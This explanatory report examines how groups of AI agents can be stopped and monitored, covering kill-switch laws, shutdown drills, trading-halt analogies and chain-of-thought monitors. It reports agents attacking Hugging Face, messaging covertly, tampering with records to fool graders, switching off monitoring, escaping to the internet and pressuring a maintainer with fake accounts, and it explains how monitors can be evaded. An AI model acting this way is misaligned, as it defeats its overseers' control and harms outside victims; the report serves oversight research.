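Control Room works because every agent in OpenAI's research depends on a model that OpenAI runs. Agents elsewhere may be able to switch models. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor with understudies. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can call another company's, or one hosted abroad. The harness is small enough to run almost anywhere, so finding every copy would be difficult.

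The work may also continue after all the agents have stopped. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent does not cancel the payment, and somebody has to find out whether it has gone through. The same article describes August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that emergency controls may need to cut agents' network access and their links to the machines running their models, as well as end the agents' processes. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop similarly thought isolating one machine might not contain an agent with access to many services. They wanted responders to work from the agent's permissions and close off everything those permissions reach.

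Some products are designed to stop groups of agents in time. Axios describes one, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue, but it covers only what a customer has connected to it.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the US authorities' options in order from the most precise to the bluntest. Each option becomes relevant when the earlier ones have failed.

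| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or company using the agent | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached |
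| Force a disconnection from the internet | Network companies | There are many routes, and missing one is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent is running abroad |

The last step, cutting power to the data centre, is much less reliable than people tend to assume. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. Data centres also have their own generators, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The right building may also be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller sites can do it.

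A deceived operator, an unknown account and a late alert may not be independent failures. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable hostile system would try to cause all three together, for instance by giving its operators false records so that nobody thinks of ordering a stop. Their scenario is hypothetical, and no real agent is known to have done all of this.

Stopping most of a group of agents may achieve very little if the rest can multiply. Suppose a stop reaches 99% of a group of 1,000, leaving ten agents. If every agent, including each new copy, can start one more copy an hour, the group doubles hourly and exceeds its original size in seven hours. If the survivors cannot start copies, the same stop has removed nearly all of the danger. The guidance on limiting what agents can start is therefore at least as important as the off switch. Colgan and colleagues similarly say that pulling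 the plug is unlikely to work on a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

### Drills and the October guide

Organisations should find out before an emergency whether any sub-agent keeps running after a shutdown. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. Agents would get no access until they had passed.

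A good drill would also check for things that have remained after agents were stopped in the past, including background programs, scheduled jobs, unexpired tokens and messages waiting for other agents. Drills are probably best at finding mistakes of this kind. They are less informative about a strategic agent, which might recognise a drill and comply. This matters less if the agent can be stopped without its cooperation.

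The US government now also recommends drills. On 16 October 2026, NIST issued a guide, written with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to incidents that arise while organisations train or test highly capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices are grouped into five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The guide defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. National Law Review notes that it also has a category for near misses, which most early safeguards did not record.

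To prepare, organisations should build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, use each machine only once where possible, and restrict anything that would let an agent's activity resume later. The guide singles out copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running a model where nobody is monitoring it, either of which could put a copy out of the switch's reach.

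The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the later stages. Under these practices, organisations should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break or are tampered with. They should preserve the model and its environment for investigators. Before restarting the agents, they should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. Such a check would have helped OpenAI in July, when it made a repair and put agents back to work beside a service that still had other ways out.

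The guide's main weakness is that it is mainly for the organisations that train and test agents, although about half of some 30 incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October affected an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The guide tells a laboratory to revoke the credentials it controls, but an agent may also hold credentials for somebody else's systems, which only the victim can revoke. An executive at Mitiga, a security company, wrote the article, but the gap is plain from the guide's own wording.

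### The harm a stop can do

In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji warn that broader shutdowns may cause more damage and disruption. For example, disconnecting a data centre affects everyone who uses it, rather than the single task affected by disconnecting one chip. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, so shutdowns are most disruptive in the worst cases.

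Before ordering a stop, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. Each question takes time to answer. Preparing answers in advance would save some of that time, but nobody can know beforehand where an escaped agent will be.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, for fear that attackers would misuse them. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it had to disable the models for everybody, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts. British customers lost access without warning. The shutdown worked on models that had not escaped or resisted, but it cut off many more users than the order covered.

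Companies bear such costs even when they choose to stop. After the July attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code, and it says that meeting its new security standards has been very expensive and caused long delays. A company that expects this may hesitate to stop its agents. If the only switch halts everything, people will probably wait until they are certain, which is a reason to make narrow stops easy.

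### Who may order a stop

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House in late July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. Violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

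The bill has not become law. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) described it as stalled on 20 September. Other members of Congress have introduced similar bills, but on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one of them, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

California may move sooner. On 18 November, a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The panel also recommended requiring developers of large systems to show that they can shut them down, Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model off the market. The British government rejected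 a kill switch amendment, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

A legal power to order a stop solves the problem of an unwilling company, but it does little about an unreachable copy or a slow decision. Involving a government department could make the decision even slower. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately against an intrusion. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and give much less detail on how to carry out the decision. The requirement to demonstrate a shutdown seems more useful than the power to order one, because it would expose these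 problems before an emergency.

### What trading halts have shown

Stock exchanges have the longest record of halting algorithms that react to each other. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, and computers now do most of the trading that the breakers interrupt.

The best case for a short pause comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large automated sale of futures on the S&P 500 share index ran short of buyers. Fast trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and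 soon began to recover.

Five seconds was enough because the programs were responding to each other's latest trades, and the pause gave buyers time to return. But the pause did not cover other exchanges, where many individual shares kept falling afterward and some sold for a penny. One episode also does not prove that the pause caused the recovery.

Regulators afterwards added five-minute halts for individual shares and funds whose prices moved too far. On 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening, this rule triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket. Each halt followed the rule, but together the halts made this harder, because traders had trouble doing it when either the fund or some of its shares had stopped trading. Some funds' prices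 fell far below the value of what they held.

Groups of agents could have the same problem. If one agent checks payments that ten others submit, stopping the checker alone could leave the ten waiting, retrying or carrying on unchecked. Whoever designs the switch has to know which agents depend on each other, and the switch may have to stop them in a particular order.

China's experiment shows what can happen when traders see a halt coming. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. The two limits were close together, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had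 a strong reason to sell before the second limit closed the market.

Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders who fear being locked in may trade earlier as the price nears the limit, which makes the halt more likely. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reach a similar result with a model in which volatility rises near the threshold. The effect is harder to measure in real markets, because a price falling fast enough to approach a limit might well have reached it anyway.

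A strategic agent could have the same incentive. If it can tell that a stop is coming, it may hurry to finish a transfer or start a copy first. OpenAI's half-hour review avoids this risk only if the agent does not learn about the alert. Pausing the agent before investigating would remove the opportunity, but it would make every false alarm more disruptive. A compromise would be to suspend irreversible actions, such as payments and outgoing data, during the review.

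### Where the comparison breaks down

An exchange has advantages over anyone trying to stop agents. Every trade in a contract passes through its computers, so a halt reaches all the participants at once, wherever they are, and they cannot keep trading there by running more copies of their programs. OpenAI's research systems have a comparable central point in Control Room, but agents on the open internet do not.

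An exchange also has a simple trigger for halting trading, because everybody can see a price fall by 7%, whereas agents that are stealing data may look much like agents that are working properly. An exchange can often cancel bad trades too, but nobody can undo the publication of a private database. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from their earlier levels.

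Traders also have motives that agents may lack. They may rush to trade before a halt, but they want the exchange to survive so they can trade the next day, and they could lose their licences for attacking it. An agent that cares only about finishing its task has no such reason to leave the switch alone. The record of trading halts is therefore a better guide to accidental cascades among agents than to deliberate evasion.

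The comparison would be closer for the controlled markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose, in which agents have to make their deals through shared infrastructure. The market's operator could halt every deal there at once and reverse some of them. It would still have to decide how much warning to give, and it could not halt deals made outside the market.

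## Whether monitoring keeps up with groups of agents

OpenAI can cut off a research job in 35 seconds, but only after a person or a program has decided that the job is a problem. When tens of thousands of agents run at once, people cannot read everything the agents do, so companies use other AI models, called monitors, to read the records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

### What a monitor can watch

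A monitor can watch what agents tell each other, what they write while reasoning, and what they do, such as running commands, opening files and making network connections. Watching actions works if the record is complete, the agents cannot change it, and harmful work looks different from ordinary work. But single steps often look ordinary. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside address each seem normal, and only the sequence reveals a breach. In a group, three different agents might take those steps, so a monitor that follows each agent separately would miss the sequence.

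A company can read agents' messages only if it knows where the agents talk. It can record messages in the collaboration tool it gives them, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 talked through a package service that nobody had meant for conversation. The messages can also be hard to understand. Wijk and colleagues often needed a lot of context to interpret them, partly because the agents had developed their own jargon. For example, the agents described one as "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer in a way they thought the grader would reject.

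An agent's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, if the agent plans in writing and doesn't disguise what it writes. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models about to cheat often said so plainly, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could detect these passages. A person would struggle to find the same cheat in 10,000 lines of code. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, considers the method promising but possibly fragile, and recommends using it alongside other safety measures.

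### Why a group might be easier to catch

A monitor that rarely catches any one misbehaving agent can still be very likely to catch at least one in a large group. Suppose 700 agents misbehave and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged. The chance that the monitor misses all of them is 0.99^700, or about 0.09%, so the chance that it flags at least one is more than 99.9%. One flag may be enough, because an investigator who follows it could find the others.

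The calculation assumes independence. If all 700 agents run the same model and copy the same method, the monitor may detect the method in every agent or in none. The table compares these two extremes.

| Misbehaving agents | Chance of at least one flag if each detection is independent | Chance if the monitor flags all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 700 | 99.9% | 1% |

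The monitor flags seven of the 700 agents on average in both cases. If detections are independent, it flags roughly seven each time. If the agents share a blind spot, it usually flags none, but one time in a hundred it flags all 700. Real groups probably fall in between, but agents that share their discoveries become more alike, which moves them closer to the second case.

False alarms also weaken the argument. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless agents, 20,000 harmless agents will produce 20 false alarms on average. At least one flag is almost certain whether or not anyone is attacking, so a single flag is weak evidence of an attack. Adding the 700 attackers raises the expected number of flags from 20 to 27. If the monitor checked this many agents every day, false alarms alone would produce 27 or more flags about one day in 13.

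Reviewers can recover much of the advantage by looking for flags that have something in common. Suppose 1,000 of the agents use one particular service. If all of them are harmless, they should produce one false alarm on average, and seven or more only about once in 12,000 times. Seven flags from that service would be strong evidence of a problem, whereas seven extra flags scattered across the company would not. This assumes that the false alarms are independent, but one confusing task given to many harmless agents could also set off a cluster.

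### OpenAI's test in hindsight

The attack on Hugging Face provides the most striking evidence that monitoring can cope with capable groups of agents. OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the cybersecurity tests where the attack began. The company later concluded that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, it also found that the automatic reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

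The claim is believable because the agents reasoned so openly. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their records were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions. These agents discussed the tampering in their chain of thought and did not seem interested in disguising that reasoning. They wanted to fool an automatic grader that they apparently expected to check only their actions.

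Even so, OpenAI knew what had happened when it made this assessment, and during its investigation it had used that knowledge to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. The monitors would probably do well against the same attack, but that is a poor guide to how they would do against one that works differently, which they may miss.

The claim also leaves out false alarms. A monitor could catch the case that mattered by flagging nearly everything, so its usefulness depends on how many false alarms it would have raised. If the agents had discovered that a monitor was reading their reasoning, some might have tried to fool it as they tried to fool the grader.

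A forward test would avoid most of these problems. The company would freeze the monitor and its alarm threshold, then run the monitor on new work, including attacks planted by people who had not helped to build it. It would count both misses and false alarms. The test would still be imperfect, because agents may recognise it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI found that six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test. The figure was 5% to 24% in the sessions it analysed from real use of Codex.

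SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's latest monitor performed perfectly in one such test, where an agent tries to sabotage changes to code. But OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitors miss in ordinary, open-ended work. The research model's escape to the live internet in September, which OpenAI's monitoring flagged within 15 minutes, is better evidence than the hindsight result because nobody knew about the escape beforehand. Still, one detection is not enough to estimate a miss rate, since an escape that the monitors missed might never have come to light.

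### Gaps in coverage

Monitoring can't catch problems in activity it doesn't cover. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR published the results on 22 October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The researchers estimated that the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of activity by internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The researchers also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor, and two settings that could turn monitoring off for new agents.

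Evenly spread gaps in monitoring would hardly help a large group avoid detection. With 75% coverage, the system would monitor 525 of 700 agents. If it had an independent 1% chance of catching each of those, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. But a gap may cover a whole tool or type of work. In July, a whole set of tests had no chain-of-thought monitoring, so the gap covered every attacker. A strategic group could also look for a gap and move its work there.

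The researchers asked whether agents could evade monitoring, not whether any had. OpenAI has since confirmed that agents running two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, switched monitoring off. The researchers had advised OpenAI to check that monitoring is running, separate agents more thoroughly from the monitoring system, and review agents' work at regular intervals instead of only at the end of a task.

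These findings describe the system on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It also says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose the content of any removals.

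Gaps in monitoring matter more if agents can use them to do something lasting. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find and remove it, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

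### AI that watches AI

Monitors also have to be capable enough to interpret what they review. In an experiment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents tried to carry out a second task alongside their assigned one, while another model checked their actions for signs of the second task. Detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. This is a problem for a company whose newest model is also its strongest, because the most capable monitor available may be that same model or a closely related one.

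A monitor closely related to the model it reviews may miss the same problems. Exame describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it read only the log of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified, but OpenAI has not explained the result or disclosed how many records the comparison included. In other experiments, reading the reasoning sometimes helped a monitor notice problems that it missed in the actions alone.

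A monitor from another company might not share the blind spot. But OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Companies have commercial reasons to keep a model's raw reasoning away from competitors, so outside monitors may often have less to read. A company may then have to choose between its own monitor, which can read both reasoning and actions, and another company's, which can read only actions.

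The investigation of the July attack had similar difficulties. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI to read the records, and it was often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also altered parts of about 7% of the records. One AI reviewer's summary of an agent's disguised attempt to insert malicious code at Hugging Face did not make clear that the attempt was malicious. A second AI reviewer, meant to check the first, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the attempt.

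The investigators found no evidence that either reviewer had deliberately played the incident down. But the second check apparently made the account less accurate, which suggests that two AI reviewers shouldn't be counted as two independent opinions. One agent's approval of another's actions may be especially misleading. During the attack, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A monitor that read only the first agent's reasoning after that message might have concluded that the agent had permission.

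### How a model's reasoning becomes less open

Training can teach a model to mention its shortcuts less often. In the Google training run that Cheng quotes, the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, according to its *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), which gives the result as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write there.

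The effect on a monitor could be worse than those percentages suggest, because signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased at the same rate, from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46 and the mentioned ones would fall from 89 to 80. A monitor that read only the reasoning would find about a tenth fewer shortcuts, although the real number had grown by a quarter.

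In 2025, OpenAI found that penalising "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought did not stop most misbehaviour and made models hide their intent. Developers can avoid this by leaving the chain of thought out of the scoring, but to train a model to act better, they then have to detect misbehaviour in some other way.

Models could also hide their reasoning deliberately, although earlier models were mostly bad at it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that gave more than 13 models instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. Most succeeded less than 10% of the time, though they followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. In one example, GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word four more times after detecting that it had used it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their success rate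 by four percentage points at most.

Newer results are less reassuring. Google's Gemini 4 Argon normally writes readable reasoning, but it can often defeat a monitor when it has a reason to, according to Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon*. Doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, which gives some protection against difficult attacks. But a group could perhaps avoid part of this loss in performance by giving each agent an easier piece of the work. Cheng also points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had unusually strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

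Reasoning can also become less informative even when a model is not trying to hide it. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. Computing power is one reason. A small model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a larger model that writes little and can sometimes match its performance, but it needs more computation. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so this control alone does not show that a model is deceptive.

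Even without such changes, a chain of thought is only a partial account of a model's reasoning. Exame describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later found that a hint can influence the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. Some of the reasoning that seemed misleading may therefore have been just incomplete, but a monitor looking for a mention of the hint would miss its influence either way.

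### Signals that do not need the agent's openness

A company can detect some misbehaviour without relying on what agents write. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI after detecting its agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity tests but did not stop the tests. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led to the discovery of the attack, but Hugging Face had already shut the agents out.

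The target of an attack can also notice it. On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching the website of Epoch AI, an AI research group, for administrator logins and restricted test records. Trajectory Labs, the company testing the agents, had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this. Epoch AI's staff noticed the suspicious traffic and gave the agents a way to write to people, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

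In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages on that line and 36,411 requests to a decoy. They posed as Epoch AI employees in some of the messages, which made the messages unreliable evidence of who was calling, but the requests to the decoy exposed the agents regardless of who they claimed to be. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its own systems. A decoy should cause few false alarms because agents have little reason to access it during ordinary work, though an agent that recognises the decoy can avoid it.

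Messages and chains of thought help monitors only to the extent that agents write openly in them. Records of network connections, credential use and requests to a decoy are useful even when agents are not open, provided that the agents cannot alter them. But this evidence often appears only after an agent has started to act, and it may not show what the agent intends. Forty agents sending 12,000 requests an hour are easy to notice, but a single agent that logs in once with a valid stolen password may leave nothing unusual in the traffic. In that case, the agent's reasoning could be the only warning.

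## Whether early fixes create false confidence

False confidence is trust in a safeguard beyond what the evidence supports. A lack of reported incidents can create it, because nothing is reported either when safeguards work or when an agent logs in with a stolen password and nobody notices. A recent repair can create it too, as can good results from tests that the agents recognised as tests. False confidence does the most harm when it leads people to give agents more access.

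### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a company has fixed a fault and thinks the fix is equally likely to be robust or fragile. A robust fix never fails, while a fragile one stops confused agents but not strategic ones. If the company has run only weak agents since the repair, a year without failures leaves the probability that the fix is robust at 50%, because a fragile fix would have produced the same result.

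Now suppose the agents are strategic and a fragile fix fails in half of all months. If the company notices 20% of failures, it will see a failure in 10% of months, and a fragile fix will look fine in the other 90%. After one quiet month, the chance that the fix is robust is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 53%. If the company notices 90% of failures, a fragile fix will look fine in only 55% of months, and one quiet month raises the chance to 65%.

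More quiet months help only if the company has a fresh chance of noticing each failure. The last column of the table instead assumes that there is a 20% chance that the company's monitors can see this kind of failure at all, and that if they can't, they miss it every time.

| Quiet months | Weak agents only | Company notices 20% of failures | Company notices 90% of failures | 20% chance that monitors see every failure, 80% that they see none |
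|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 65% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 63% | 95% | 55% |
| 12 | 50% | 78% | 99.9% | 56% |

With a possible blind spot of this kind, the chance that the fix is robust never rises above 56%, no matter how long a company goes without seeing a failure. The company can learn more by testing whether it would notice a failure than by waiting another year.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude missed one of four incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search covered about 141,000 transcripts, while a later, wider search selected 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found all four incidents and nothing else as serious.

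The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check on it. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so this one probably catches more than half. But it could still be missing one incident in five, since a search that caught 80% would find all four 41% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

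A clean test result can also create false confidence. In November 2025, UK AISI found that none of three Anthropic models sabotaged safety research, but warned that a sophisticated model might do so only when confident of success. In April 2026, it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The November test used different models, so it may not have missed anything, but a model that never starts sabotage in one test may still continue it in another.

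### The warnings before OpenAI's restart

OpenAI had several warnings about its sandboxes before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced the 27 June alert to the cybersecurity tests and worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff nevertheless advised that the tests did not need to stop.

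On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI reports that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it about six weeks earlier and other responders had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders had the service fixed to prevent a takeover, the problem they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Confidence in the repair cannot explain the decision in June, because nothing had been repaired yet. The staff may have trusted the sandbox, which OpenAI says it had tested and validated, or they may have expected strange network activity from agents taking a hacking test. The restart in July is better evidence of false confidence. By then, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a service, and it put agents back to work beside that service about a day after rebuilding it. But ignorance was part of the cause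 here too, because staff who didn't know about the message board had no reason to ask whether the repair would prevent another.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes a harsher judgement from Jake Williams, a member of the security firm's faculty. He argues that OpenAI's security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting the package service and should have added monitoring to catch the next exploit, and he calls the failure to do so negligence. This criticism doesn't depend much on hindsight, because even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, the team could have suspected that agents that had found one flaw might find another.

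The case suggests that the decision to restart should be separate from the repair and based on its own evidence. A repair can be finished once agents can no longer exploit a known flaw, but a restart also requires some reason to think that they won't find another way and that somebody will notice if they do. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who can approve a restart.

### When a safeguard invites more access

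People sometimes take more risks because a safeguard makes them feel safer, which researchers call risk compensation. The best-known study is *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) by the economist Sam Peltzman. From the 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. Peltzman used deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict deaths in the following years, and found that actual deaths were no lower than predicted. He concluded that the equipment had saved some car occupants but had also led drivers to be less careful, which killed more pedestrians.

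Critics objected that Peltzman's result depended heavily on which factors he used in his prediction. Leon Robertson compared cars built under the new rules with older cars and concluded that the rules had saved many thousands of lives. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt laws across the United States. They found that belts reduced deaths overall and saw no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. However, belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated.

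Drivers seem to compensate for some safety equipment. When researchers compared Munich taxis with and without antilock brakes, the two groups had about the same number of accidents, apparently because the drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively. James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) concludes that people are more likely to compensate if they know about a safety measure, if it affects them, if they gain by taking more risk, and if they are free to do so.

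These conditions often apply to companies that use AI agents. A company knows which safeguards it has installed, and its agents become more useful when it gives them more access. In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." It offers programmers a ready-made isolated environment so that Claude Code can run unattended, without anyone approving each action.

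This can be a sensible trade. A driver with better brakes can go a little faster and still be safer than before. But people have false confidence when they overestimate the safeguard. Suppose a company believes a fix prevents 95% of failures, and therefore gives its agents access that makes each failure ten times as damaging. It expects half as much harm as before, since 0.05 × 10 is 0.5. If the fix prevents only 80% of failures, the harm will be double what it was before either change.

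Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused a year earlier. That looks like compensation of this kind. But Anthropic also explains that agents can now do work that once required a person or a team, so denying them access means giving up more useful work. Access might have grown for that reason even if the safeguards had not improved. Anthropic's data on users are mixed too. Experienced users of Claude Code let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have changed how they supervise it as well as how much.

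A clearer example comes from AISI, whose job includes testing whether models are dangerous. Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports on tests in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. AISI had not considered explicit limits clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Confidence in the training apparently made the limits seem less important, and agents went on to target real people and organisations.

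As with Peltzman's pedestrians, the people who bear the extra risk may not be the ones who benefit from it. A company that gives its agents more freedom gets more work out of them, but outsiders whose systems the agents attack gain nothing. The company may therefore accept more risk than it would if it bore all the damage itself, even if it judges its safeguards correctly.

### Tests that agents recognise

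In the most serious of AISI's cases in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attack failed. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

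In October, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which they replayed the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted into that summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet.

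Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question. Questioning alone would have given a developer false confidence in these models.

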